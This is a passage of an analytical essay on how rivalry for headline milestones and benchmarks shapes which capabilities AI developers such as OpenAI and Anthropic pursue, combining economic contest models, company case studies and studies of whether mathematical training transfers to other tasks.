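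If they both spent 1 instead, their chances would still be even, but each would earn 18 from other research and 38 in total. But either could then cheat by raising its effort to about 3.5, which would increase its expected earnings to about 44 and reduce its rival's to about 27. The companies that agreed to the olympiad organisers' request to wait in 2025 were in a similar position to that rival, because they held back while OpenAI announced.

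With four developers, each spends only 3.75, but the total rises from 10 to 15. Together they give up other research worth 30 to compete for a prize worth 40. As the number of developers grows, the amount they give up approaches the full value of the prize.

Changing the other assumptions has large effects, as the table shows.

| Case | Headline effort by each developer | Total headline effort | What each can expect |
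|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal developers | 5 | 10 | 30 |
| Both agree to hold back | 1 | 2 | 38 |
| Four equal developers | 3.75 | 15 | 22.5 |
| Two developers, prize of 80 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| Two developers, one four times as effective per unit | 3.2 | 6.4 | 45.6 and 21.6 |
| Two developers, loser gets 44% of the 40 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 38.8 |

The last case uses the split of citations that Hill and Stein measured in biology. Winning is then worth only 4.8 more than losing, so the developers barely race. If they instead believed that the penalty for losing was 59%, as the biologists did, each would spend about 2.1, more than three times as much. Both calculations assume that the loser still finishes and gets its share. A mistaken belief about the prize can therefore cause much of the racing.

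The model leaves out several things that could overturn its prediction. In the model, somebody always wins, however little effort the developers make, so most of the effort looks wasted. But a harder push may produce a useful result years sooner. The developers also compete only once, whereas real companies compete repeatedly and could punish a rival that broke an agreement to hold back. The model also omits any harm that a rushed system might do to everyone, including the winner.

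The model's most important assumption is that headline work takes effort away from everything else. If each unit of headline effort also produced the 2 units of value that other research yields, both developers would put all 10 units into the headline and give up nothing. Putting a lot of effort into a milestone is therefore not by itself evidence of waste. To know what a company gave up, outsiders would need to know what the same people and chips would otherwise have produced.

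### Which research loses out?

The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom studied what happens when an employee has several tasks but the employer can measure only some of them. Suppose an AI researcher on a fixed salary is happy to split her 40-hour week equally between raising a model's exam score and making the model more dependable. Her employer values both, but then offers a bonus for each extra exam point. Every hour she spends on dependability now costs her bonus money, so she spends more of her time on the exam score. The score rises, but the model becomes less dependable, and the employer may end up worse off.

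*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) presents a model that can explain why employers pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and employees respond strongly to bonuses. A headline milestone can act like a bonus even if nobody intends it to. Journalists and investors can see a gold medal much more easily than how often a model invents a source, so a company that wants their attention has a reason to work towards the medal.

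This would not happen if the two tasks helped each other. If training a model to write careful proofs also made it more careful with sources, rewarding careful proofs would improve both. A company could also measure dependability, or give the two tasks to different teams so that neither team has to choose. But the teams may still need the same chips, and the managers who allocate them would face the same temptation.

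Other economists have asked which problems competing firms choose to work on. Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) conclude in *On the Direction of Innovation* that competition puts too many resources into the problems with the highest returns, and that firms tackle good problems too soon. In a 2017 draft of the paper, they trace this to the lack of property rights in unsolved problems. Nobody can reserve a problem, so a team that waits may lose it.

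For example, suppose a famous problem is worth 30, an obscure one is worth 10, and one team would be enough to solve either. If all the teams working on a problem have an equal chance of solving it first, three teams will crowd onto the famous one, because each can expect 10, the same as a team working alone on the obscure one. The four teams then produce results worth 40, which two teams could have produced. Because of this competition, each team does no better than if every problem were worth only 10.

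A problem that nobody solves today may be cheaper to solve later. According to a seminar abstract, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2017) argue in *The Direction of Innovation* that a planner for society would take the future value of an unsolved problem into account, but a competitive market does not. The cost of solving Olympiad problems has fallen very quickly, if Cline's figure of 12 cents for a 30-point score in 2026 is anywhere near right. A company that wanted only the solutions, and did not care about being first, could have saved money by waiting a year.

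In *The direction of innovation*, Bryan and Lemus (2017) model firms that race to make easy but less valuable discoveries, and that also work on difficult inventions when they can keep a larger share of the value. This at first seems to contradict the previous model, but the two are compatible because in both a firm follows its own expected reward. A benchmark record that a company can set in a month might be an example of the easy discovery, and a Millennium problem an example of the difficult, high-return one. Bryan and Lemus add that prizes may not correct the distortion. A policy that did would have to account for inventions that firms could have made but didn't, and a prize committee rarely knows what those were.

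These predictions matter most when resources are scarce. OpenAI gave one model about 4,000 mathematical problems, and each solution took a few hours of computing on average, so the company could work on a famous problem without neglecting obscure ones. But it also moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes when it thought a solution was close. Skilled staff and the largest computing runs are still scarce enough for the choice of problem to matter. Tackling a problem early may also be right if its solution has large immediate benefits or makes many other problems easier. None of these models includes evidence about whether developers have actually changed their research in these ways.

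### When do competing models become alike?

If every developer aims at the same leaderboard, they might all end up building much the same model. Raman and colleagues examined this in a model where each developer divides its investment among several capabilities, such as coding and writing. Developers differ in how well they turn investment into capability. Each wants to win as many comparisons with its rivals as possible, after subtracting what it spends:

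payoff = Σₖ wₖ × (average chance of beating a rival at capability k) − cost of total investment

The weight wₖ is the importance of capability k on the leaderboard, and the weights add up to 1. Developers in the model only need to care how good their AI systems are relative to their rivals', and don't have to aim at a particular public leaderboard.

When developers all turn investment into capability in the same way, there is a stable outcome in which they are equally strong, because they have the same incentives and make the same choices. If they differ only slightly, their strengths are nearly equal, provided that small differences don't set off large reactions.

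Large differences can lead developers to specialise. Raman and colleagues give an example with two equally weighted capabilities, where each developer gets four times as much from investing in its stronger one. Each then invests only in that one, and at that point a small investment in its weaker capability would return only half the amount invested.

But developers with different abilities can still build similar models. In another example, one capability counts for 65% of the result, and the two developers have very different methods of improving it. Each invests only in its own best method, yet their models end up with almost identical profiles because the leaderboard's weights make the same capability worthwhile for both.

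Developers can also come closer in overall performance while having different strengths. In the model, this happens when returns diminish and a developer that has fallen behind can still improve quickly. Those behind can still make the easy improvements that the leader has already made.

The data fit this last pattern fairly well. Using ratings for 422 models from March 2024 to September 2026, Raman and colleagues found that developers' new models tended to improve most where the developer had been furthest behind. Each additional 10 points of gap was associated with 4.8 points more improvement. The gap between the leader and the tenth-ranked model fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. Some differences lasted, however. Anthropic consistently did worse in the English category than its overall strength and the category's difficulty would suggest, while Cohere, a smaller developer,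 did better than expected in creative writing.

Leaderboards may not have caused the gaps to narrow, since companies also learn from each other's publications, hire each other's staff and buy similar chips. Raman and colleagues say that their results do not establish a cause. The model would predict less convergence if developers behind the leader ran out of ways to improve, or if one developer could far outspend the rest for a long time.

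A more important limitation for headline milestones is that a slightly better system in this model earns a slightly higher payoff, whether or not it comes first. The first company to prove a famous conjecture gets a reward that the second does not, which is closer to the contest with a prize of 40. Together, the two models suggest that competition for milestones could become fiercer as developers become more equal. In the table, headline effort is 10 when two developers are equally effective and 6.4 when one is four times as effective as the other, because extra effort is then less likely to change who wins.

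### Who chooses the test?

The weights on a leaderboard determine which capabilities are most worth improving, so a developer can gain by getting the weights changed instead of improving its model. Suppose company A's model scores 80 in coding and 60 in writing, while company B's scores 60 and 80. With equal weights, both average 70. If A persuades the organisers to give coding a weight of 60%, A wins by 72 to 68.

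Esposito and Zhang include this possibility in a model of how benchmarks lose their value. A test question is most informative when it is about as hard as the best models can manage. As models improve, older questions become too easy to distinguish between them, and questions that have leaked into training data are even less informative. Somebody therefore has to keep writing hard new questions, which gives companies repeated chances to influence the choice.

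In the model, a company can spend effort ℓ on influence. The weight on question j then becomes:

new weight = original weight + λ × ℓ × a

Here *a* is how much the question favours the company, and λ is how easily outsiders can sway the benchmark's designers. The company's incentive to seek influence grows with λ and with the reward for a higher score. Companies should therefore try harder to influence a benchmark that affects regulation or sales than one that only researchers read.

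Esposito and Zhang think a sponsor's influence is more likely to affect which questions a benchmark includes than the numerical weights. A designer could leave out a kind of failure that embarrasses the sponsor, or retire a set of questions once the sponsor starts doing badly on them. Companies have even more freedom with open problems, because they can try many and announce only the ones they solve. OpenAI disclosed roughly how many problems it had tried before its October release, so readers can at least compare successes with attempts.

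There is little evidence for this part of the model. In the pay data, workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than workers on the easiest quarter. Esposito and Zhang infer that people who can write hard test questions are scarce, but the data do not cover question-writing separately or measure influence. The prediction would fail if designers were fully independent (λ = 0), or if the reputational damage from being caught exceeded the gain from a better score. It would also fail if companies' models had the same strengths, because no choice of questions would then favour one over another. Raman and colleagues found lasting differences, which suggests that companies still have something to gain.

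To limit influence, Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the live questions secret while publishing how the benchmark's managers choose them, who writes them and who pays. Secrecy prevents developers from training on the questions, and open procedures make biased selection easier to notice. This works only if outsiders trust the people who hold the questions, and if those people don't depend on a company whose models they test.

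## Does rivalry decide which capabilities developers pursue?

Economic models predict that competitors will crowd onto the most prestigious problems, but a developer with no interest in headlines might choose the same problems for other reasons. OpenAI's and Anthropic's projects, and their timing, suggest that the desire for headlines has affected when developers undertook particular projects more than which capabilities they pursued. Competition for customers seems to have had a larger effect on which capabilities they pursued.

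Besides wanting headlines, a developer might choose a capability because a computer can check the results, which makes training easier, or because customers will pay for it. It might also want a model that can do AI research, since that would speed up its later work. These reasons often overlap. For example, coding is fairly easy to check, sells well and makes up much of an AI researcher's day, so it is hard to infer a company's motives from its interest in coding. Cases where the explanations predict different choices are more useful.

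| If this decides | Developers should | Evidence against it would be |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry for headlines | Choose tasks the public recognises, and hurry when a rival is close | Years of work on tasks that few outsiders noticed |
| Ease of checking | Start with mathematics, code and games, whatever their rivals do | Equal effort in fields where success takes months to judge |
| Commercial demand | Follow paying customers, and drop other work when a product is in trouble | Long support for abilities that nobody was yet buying |
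| Automating AI research | Favour coding, experiments and long unsupervised tasks, and use the results in-house | Neglect of tools that their own researchers could use |

### Why did OpenAI choose mathematics?

OpenAI was working on mathematics well before the public paid much attention. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) described GPT-f, a language model that wrote proofs in Metamath, a formal language that a computer can check. They expected theorem proving to require general reasoning, so progress on it would be progress on reasoning more broadly. Because proofs could be checked quickly, a program could search through many attempts, and a model could generate new problems to train on. They compared theorem proving to learning Go, and the success of DeepMind's AlphaZero encouraged them to think theorem proving might work too.

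GPT-f proved 56% of the theorems in its test, compared with 21% for the previous best system. The paper also claimed as a first that the Metamath community had adopted some of the model's proofs. But few people outside the field had heard of Metamath, so this was a poor way to attract press coverage. A competitor did influence the choice of what to work on, though mainly by showing that a method worked.

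The grade-school math problems had a similar purpose. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) noted that language models matched people on many tasks but were bad at reasoning in several steps, because one early mistake usually ruined the rest. They wanted problems that were hard for the models but not hopeless, so they chose ones that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. They estimated that a model trained with the usual method would need 10¹⁶ parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns) to solve 80% of them, more than 50,000 times as many as their largest model had.

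They therefore tried another method. A model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program marked each one right or wrong by its final answer. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were right. Given a new problem, the first model again wrote 100 solutions, and the verifier picked the one it rated most likely to be correct. This improved scores about as much as making the model 30 times larger.

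"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems", a paper from OpenAI, describes a method that depends on final answers being easy to check. OpenAI also released the paper's 8,500 problems to the public, which helped its competitors too.

OpenAI kept working on mathematics even when it had a much more obvious source of income. Hunter Lightman joined the company in 2022 and worked on MathGen, a small team that taught models to solve high-school competition problems, while his colleagues launched ChatGPT. According to TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI's quest to make AI do anything for you*, the breakthrough came in 2023, when OpenAI combined a language model with reinforcement learning and test-time compute. This led to o1, the company's first reasoning model, in the autumn of 2024.

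OpenAI took staff and chips from other projects to build o1. Lightman said research at the company was "bottom up", and that it backed the idea once the researchers had shown evidence for it. Some former employees told TechCrunch that OpenAI could do this because it focused on making the most intelligent model rather than on products. If OpenAI had followed immediate demand, it would more likely have moved MathGen's researchers to the chatbot.

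OpenAI's leaders still give much the same reasons. In an April 2026 podcast, transcribed by The Transcript Desk in *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki called mathematics a "North Star" for the reasoning models, because a problem can be as hard as you like and still have a definite answer. It is difficult to tell whether a piece of software is good, which would explain why OpenAI favoured mathematics over everyday programming, even though programming had more customers.

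A related reason, Sébastien Bubeck told the news site The Decoder, is that one mistake can invalidate a long proof, so a model that writes such proofs must learn to find and fix its own errors. OpenAI hopes this skill will also be useful in biology and materials science.

Pachocki also connected mathematics with automating AI research, because he believes mathematical reasoning carries over to it. He pointed out that many of OpenAI's best researchers trained as mathematicians. But researchers' backgrounds are weak evidence about what will help a model.

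People seldom admit to choosing their work for the publicity, so these interviews should be read with some caution. The papers from 2020 and 2021 are better evidence because their authors didn't yet know how much attention mathematics would bring. Personal taste may also have mattered. Mark Chen told Mint that it was "a real emotional moment" when, in early 2025, a model passed his best rating as a competitive programmer.

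Headlines had more influence on developers' priorities once the models were nearly good enough for a famous test. Scientific American asked OpenAI's olympiad team why it had started preparing only a few months before the 2025 contest. Alexander Wei answered that recent results had given the team a chance of doing really well, and that it "wanted to make a mad dash to get there". The hurry makes sense only because the olympiad had a fixed date and other companies might also reach a gold-medal score.

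At an event on OpenAI's forum, however, a speaker from the company said that its staff took no pride in solving olympiad problems and that the real ambition was to advance science. This is compatible with Wei's answer, since OpenAI had spent five years on mathematics for other reasons before a small team rushed to prepare for the exam.

Something similar happened with First Proof, a challenge in which mathematicians released unpublished problems from their own research. Pachocki said the organisers gave no warning and allowed only a week. OpenAI was already training a promising model, so a researcher began giving it the problems by hand. As with Navier–Stokes, outside news determined when OpenAI tried a model it already had.

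### What was at stake in the "code red"?

On 1 December 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" in a memo to OpenAI's staff. Google had released Gemini 3 about two weeks earlier, and it had outperformed OpenAI's models on independent benchmarks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reports that Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and told staff to delay other work, including advertising and autonomous agents.

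Altman's requests were mostly about the product. Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares 'Code Red' Alert* quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that he wanted ChatGPT to be faster, more reliable, more personal and able to answer more kinds of questions. Customers would notice these improvements, but none would be an industry first or set a record.

OpenAI had reason to worry about losing customers. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) reported that Gemini's app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million, while preliminary figures showed fewer visits to ChatGPT in November than in October. ChatGPT still had more than 800 million users a week. Among business customers, Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, put OpenAI's market share at 27% and Anthropic's at 40%. OpenAI disputed these figures.

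Benchmark scores did matter, partly because of their commercial consequences. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and colleagues that being overtaken by Google in raw performance would destroy OpenAI's business of selling model access to developers. In December OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which put it back on top of many closely watched benchmarks. Fidji Simo, who ran the company's applications, said the model had been in development for months and that its release date was not directly related to the code red, though the extra resources had helped. A few days later OpenAI launched an image generator to match the buzz around Google's Nano Banana. That launch looks more like competition for attention than for benchmark scores.

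Commercial demand alone doesn't explain OpenAI's decision either. OpenAI delayed advertising and shopping even though it was counting on both for future revenue. It seems to have given up some short-term income to protect the product its later income would depend on. It would have had much less reason to do this without competition from Google. Rivalry therefore changed OpenAI's priorities, but the companies were competing mainly for users.

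OpenAI planned to end the code red after eight weeks, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Altman wanted to delay the other projects rather than scrap them. OpenAI had already declared code reds over DeepSeek and Claude, and according to Fortune (2025), Google had declared one over ChatGPT three years before.

The Irish Times' *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a Financial Times article based on interviews with ten current and former employees, reports that OpenAI had moved resources from experimental work to the language models behind ChatGPT. Teams working on Sora, which generates video, and DALL-E, which generates images, felt neglected because their work seemed less relevant to the chatbot. One person said that OpenAI had also ended other projects unrelated to language models over the previous year. The market for ChatGPT explains these decisions better than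 competition for headlines does, because video and images attract a lot of public attention and a company that cared most about headlines would have had good reason to support these teams.

### Why did Anthropic start with coding?

Anthropic focused mainly on coding before 2026, and there was also a market to win there. TechCrunch noted in 2025 that Anthropic's models were particularly popular in coding tools, and that these tools were among the first AI agents people would pay for. Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models until January 2026, admired how much Anthropic had achieved in coding with fewer people and less computing power.

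Ease of checking can't explain the difference between the two companies, since both could train models on mathematics and code. Pachocki said that coding products had been secondary at OpenAI, even though its research was heading towards the abilities those products needed. The company's product strategy had followed the enormous success of ChatGPT. Anthropic had no consumer product of that size, so it had more reason to concentrate on programmers and businesses.

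Both companies could also use coding tools themselves. Pachocki said that by April 2026 OpenAI was using Codex for most of its own programming. A company that builds such tools therefore gets both a product to sell and a faster research team, and outsiders can't tell how much each benefit influenced the decision to build them.

Mathematics is a better test of Anthropic's interest in headlines. Few customers needed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so any direct commercial reason for such work was weak. Anthropic also announced its first major mathematical results after OpenAI disproved the unit-distance conjecture, so matching OpenAI is a plausible motive.

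But Levent Alpöge had been interested in the problem long before the contest, and Claude had only recently become good enough to help. Anthropic may have tested its models on open problems well before it announced anything. Claude produced the company's August result in a day and a half, so Anthropic could pursue a famous problem without giving up much coding research.

A company can also use a headline mathematical result to persuade customers that the same models will be useful for their own problems. In a business article about AI agents, OpenAI presented its Navier–Stokes result, which itself has few buyers, as an example of how it could help scientists, and then described AI as opening "a market far beyond the work we do today".

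### Did researchers still have room to explore?

Researchers at OpenAI apply to senior executives for computing "credits". According to The Irish Times, those not working on language models often had their requests refused, or got too little computing power to find out whether an idea worked. One former senior employee said the company was willing in theory to support other research, but that getting resources for it was very difficult.

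Tworek's departure is the most informative case because he had succeeded under the old system. He helped write the 2021 paper on grade-school problems and was later in the core group behind o1. When he left, he said he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses top AI researcher Jerry Tworek after seven years*.

One of Tworek's interests was continual learning, in which a model keeps learning from new information without losing what it has already learned. Developers normally release a model in a fixed form, so it doesn't permanently learn from its conversations. People close to Tworek told the Financial Times that OpenAI's leaders had rejected his requests for more staff and computing power. The dispute ended in a stand-off with Pachocki, who thought the existing kind of language model was more promising.

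Tworek explained his reasons further in a podcast, summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's former top researcher says Google caught up because OpenAI stumbled*. He said companies compete so hard to have the best model that they must constantly show strength, both to keep users and to justify what they spend on chips. He also blamed organisation charts that make it hard for teams to work together, and salaries so high that researchers don't want to risk their jobs on an idea that might fail. As a result, he said, all the major developers were improving the same technology, the transformer, and most users could not tell their best models apart.

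A large, rich company can have rigid teams and cautious employees even if it has no rivals. But rivalry has raised pay. Meta recruited five researchers who had worked on o1 and offered some pay packages worth more than $100 million.

OpenAI denies that it has abandoned exploratory work. Chen told the Financial Times that foundational research still got most of the company's computing power and investment, including hundreds of projects that came from researchers themselves. A few months before Tworek left, Pachocki, Chen and colleagues (2025) discussed in *From Vibe Coding to Vibe Researching* how to protect such research inside a product company.

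Pachocki also denied that OpenAI was neglecting continual learning. Language models can already learn a new task from examples in a prompt, and he thinks further training will make them much better at this. He reserves a large share of computing power for the methods most likely to keep improving with more of it. Using some of that power to speed up many small projects might be more efficient for a while, but he thinks OpenAI would then fail to do what mattered most.

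Both sides could be right, because OpenAI could spend most of its computing power on long-term research while refusing a method that its chief scientist considered unpromising. Chen's claim also depends on what he counts as foundational, since training a new language model could be both basic research and product development. He gave no breakdown, so outsiders can't tell whether the share of resources for unusual ideas has changed from earlier years.

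The Financial Times linked two other departures to the change in strategy, but neither person's reported complaint was about a race for milestones. Tom Cunningham, an economist, suggested that OpenAI was moving from impartial research towards work that promoted the company. Andrea Vallone, who led research on how models should behave, went to Anthropic. Two people said she had been given the "impossible" task of protecting the mental health of users who were becoming attached to ChatGPT. Employees who leave or speak to journalists are likely to be less happy than those who don't.

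Yann LeCun's departure from Meta suggests how a bad result can affect a whole team. According to Capacity, LeCun described internal conflict after the release of Meta's Llama 4 model and said Mark Zuckerberg had responded by sidelining the company's generative AI team. LeCun was not neutral, since he had long favoured a different approach to AI. But if he is right, researchers at such a company have good reason to choose a safe way to raise a score over an experiment that may take years.

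### What happens when developers set their own goals?

In late 2025 OpenAI set itself the goals of building a system with the abilities of a research intern by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Neither goal came from an existing exam or a famous list of problems. The company had discussed building an automated researcher in September 2025, before Google's Gemini 3 came out, so the aim was not a response to that model.

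Pachocki distinguishes an intern from a researcher by how long the system can work alone and how precise its instructions must be. An intern could test one idea for improving a model, while an automated researcher could take an instruction such as "Go improve model capability" and decide what to try.

In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It said its system could do well-defined tasks, under human direction, that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that people still had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. This doesn't refute the claim, since human interns need help too. But OpenAI defined the goal and measured the result itself, so no independent judge could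 settle whether it had met the goal.

Anthropic reported its own progress that month on an R&D Automation Index. It estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings.

The two companies' claims are hard to compare. Suppose each has a system that can finish 50 of 100 research tasks, but needs human help with 40 of those 50. If one company counts every finished task and the other counts only tasks finished without help, the first would report 50% and the second 10%, so the first would appear far ahead even though the systems are equally good.

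A developer that sets its own goal can choose one closer to its needs than an olympiad exam, and no competitor can get there first under exactly the same rules. If developers would rather have a useful research assistant than another medal, such goals could make the contest less wasteful. But a company that has publicly promised a result by a certain month will be embarrassed if it fails, so it may be tempted to define success generously.

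These goals could also make rivalry more intense. Unlike winning a mathematics medal, building a model that speeds up research can help a company build the next model, so a small lead might grow. Pachocki said that the quality of OpenAI's current model was becoming a determining factor in the pace of its research. He said that research managers normally try not to worry too much about immediate results, but that he now felt an urgent need to improve the models and use them. This is a reason to neglect slower projects even without a competitor, and competition makes it stronger.

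The goals also fit a change in what OpenAI wants its models to do. In April, Pachocki said mathematics was still a useful measure, but that the company was now "very focused" on making its next models useful in the real world, particularly in research. When models could hardly do arithmetic, mathematics was a good place to start because answers are easy to check. That matters less once a company thinks its models can already do valuable work in fields where success is harder to measure.

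### Has competition made AI research narrower?

If every developer pursues the same capabilities, the field may stop exploring alternatives. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020) analysed the topics of AI papers on a preprint server and found that their variety had stopped growing in recent years. Papers with authors from companies covered a narrower range of topics than academic papers but had more influence. Company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power, and did less work on other methods, on the social effects of AI and on uses such as health care.

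These data predate ChatGPT, so they can't show the effects of the present competition. They also leave out research that companies keep secret. Most importantly, researchers may have moved to deep learning because it worked better than the alternatives, in which case the narrowing of the field wasn't necessarily a mistake.

In *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, Koch and Peterson (2024) use interviews and computational analysis to trace the narrowing of AI research to the American government's adoption of benchmarks in the late 1980s. Shared scores quickly showed whether a method was an improvement and made it easier for newcomers to join the field. In their view, the scores also discouraged researchers from exploring alternatives to ever-larger deep learning models. If Koch and Peterson are right, today's frontier developers did not start the narrowing, though they may have made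 it worse.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) argue that AI researchers choose their goals badly. They describe a "goal lottery", in which luck or incentives lead researchers to adopt a goal without good scientific, engineering or social reasons. Their examples include chasing top benchmark scores, which brings money and reputation even when the scores are a poor guide to how a model performs in use. They propose replacing artificial general intelligence (AGI) with several more specific goals, and including more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

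Rivalry only partly explains OpenAI's work on mathematics. Many of the tests it used were artificial, but the grade-school problems exposed a real weakness in its models, and trying to fix it helped to produce reasoning models. A benchmark can therefore be a good research goal for a while, even if the score has little value in itself. But researchers may keep pursuing it after they have learned what they can from it, because a record score still brings attention.

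Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also point out that the field neglected deep learning for decades while the AI industry backed expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. Tworek worries about a similar mistake today. If every large developer has bet on transformers and a different design would work better, those with enough computing power to find out may never try it. Benchmarks can still help people with unpopular ideas, since a high score is hard for sceptics to dismiss, but only if those people can afford to compete.

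*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that competition on benchmarks can narrow the paths research takes even if everyone involved behaves reasonably. The winners on a popular benchmark gain prestige, citations and public trust, and others then design systems to do well on the same test. As competitive systems become more expensive, these rewards, and the power they bring, go increasingly to laboratories with industry money.

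The choice of questions in a benchmark matters as well. Branford and Kraft cite an earlier analysis of 20 question-answering benchmarks, co-written by Kraft, in which several had too many questions about men and Western places. A developer that improves its model's knowledge of Nigerian law, for example, will not raise its score on a test with no questions about Nigeria. In a review of about 100 critiques of benchmarks, Eriksson and colleagues also found that evaluators concentrate too much on models that work with text.

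These are good reasons to expect benchmarks to influence research, but they don't show how much. OpenAI's neglect of video and images, for example, fits a preference for text benchmarks, but employees attributed it to the importance of ChatGPT. A better test would be whether developers move staff and computing power away from a capability once its benchmark loses prestige. OpenAI kept working on mathematics after its models had mastered the standard exams, which suggests it wanted more than high scores, though by then it had famous open problems to aim for.

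## Do gains on headline problems carry over to other tasks?

OpenAI's leaders defend their work on mathematics partly by arguing that a model that reasons better about proofs will reason better about other things too. If they are right, pursuing milestones sacrifices little, but otherwise it takes researchers and chips away from improving models for ordinary work. Experiments on small models suggest that mathematical training improves some other abilities but can make others worse.

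### Does training on mathematics improve other abilities?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested more than 20 open-weight reasoning models on three groups of tasks: mathematics, other kinds of reasoning (such as coding, science and planning), and tasks that need little reasoning, such as following instructions. Most models that had become good at mathematics had not made similar gains on the other tasks.

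They measured this with a "transferability index":

index = 100 × (average percentage gain on other tasks) / (average percentage gain in mathematics)

For example, if a model's mathematics score rises from 40 to 60 (a 50% gain) and its coding score rises from 40 to 50 (a 25% gain), its index for coding is 50. A model that improves at mathematics but gets worse at coding has a negative index.

The models differed in size, design and training data, so Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned by supervised fine-tuning, imitating correct solutions written by a larger model. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct final answer. The table shows average scores.

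| Tasks | Before training | After supervised fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Other reasoning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 instead of 51.0, but the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.)

Both copies got better at mathematics, but the fine-tuned copy lost more than half its score on tasks that need little reasoning. It seems to have learned patterns from the larger model and applied them to tasks that didn't need them. In one example, when asked to write a resignation email, the reinforcement-learning copy produced only 14 tokens that the original model would have ranked differently, while the fine-tuned copy produced 158, including many instances of "Wait".

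This looks encouraging for OpenAI and Google, which both used reinforcement learning to prepare their olympiad models. But in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models by reinforcement learning on the same collection of problems and got different results.

| Test | Qwen3-14B, before and after | Gemma-3-12B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
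| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 → 59.6 | 69.3 → 68.1 |

Qwen got better at planning and worse at using tools, while Gemma did the opposite. Qwen's score for following instructions also fell by nearly seven points, although it had risen slightly in the experiment by Huan and colleagues.

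Cheng and colleagues think reinforcement learning mainly changes which strategies a model chooses. They sorted Qwen's answers to 240 questions by strategy and found that the average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66 after training. If they are right, a model will do better at coding problems that suit the strategies that work in mathematics, but worse at tasks that need a strategy the training made rarer.

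### How much of the transfer is real?

Part of the apparent improvement may come from models learning to format answers as the grading program expects. On ACPBench, a planning test, Huan and colleagues gave the untrained Qwen model a score of 10.7, while Cheng and colleagues gave it 54.3. After training, the two teams' scores were almost the same, at 65.4 and 66.1. The first team would therefore report a gain of 55 points and the second a gain of 12, probably because they ran the test differently.

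The same problem distorts the index. A second fine-tuned copy, trained to imitate shorter solutions, had an index of 741 for other reasoning, the highest in the controlled experiment. The index was that high almost entirely because it was calculated by dividing by two small numbers, the low starting score on ACPBench and a very small gain in mathematics.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, found that reinforcement learning on mathematics alone raised a smaller Qwen model's average on twelve general tests from 33.8 to 43.8. More than half of this gain came from two tests. On one of them, MMLU-Pro, the model had scored 9.2% before training, about what guessing among ten options would give. A fine-tuned version scored 1.1%. A score so far below guessing probably means that the marking program couldn't find answers in the model's output, not that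 the model had lost its knowledge.

But learning to format answers doesn't explain all of these gains. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on long written attempts at Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The model's coding score rose from 37.5% to 43.8% and its science score from 44.1% to 53.0%. The game teaches no programming or science, so Ren and colleagues suggest that the model carried over the habit of checking its work and backing out of dead ends. Weaker models gained less, and seemed to copy the length of the attempts without picking up this habit.

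They also found that researchers can underestimate transfer by stopping training too early. When they fine-tuned the model on 20,480 mathematics solutions for a single pass, it got worse at following instructions, much as Huan and colleagues had reported. After eight passes, it followed instructions better than before training, and its coding score had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%. However, the model became more willing to answer harmful requests.

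The amount of data also matters. In most comparisons, reinforcement learning lets a model learn from several attempts at each problem, while fine-tuning gives it one solution. When Hou and colleagues used equal numbers of attempts, about 138,000, fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning on general tests. Their best mixture of training data did better, but 90% of it came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning, so it was not really an alternative to reinforcement learning.

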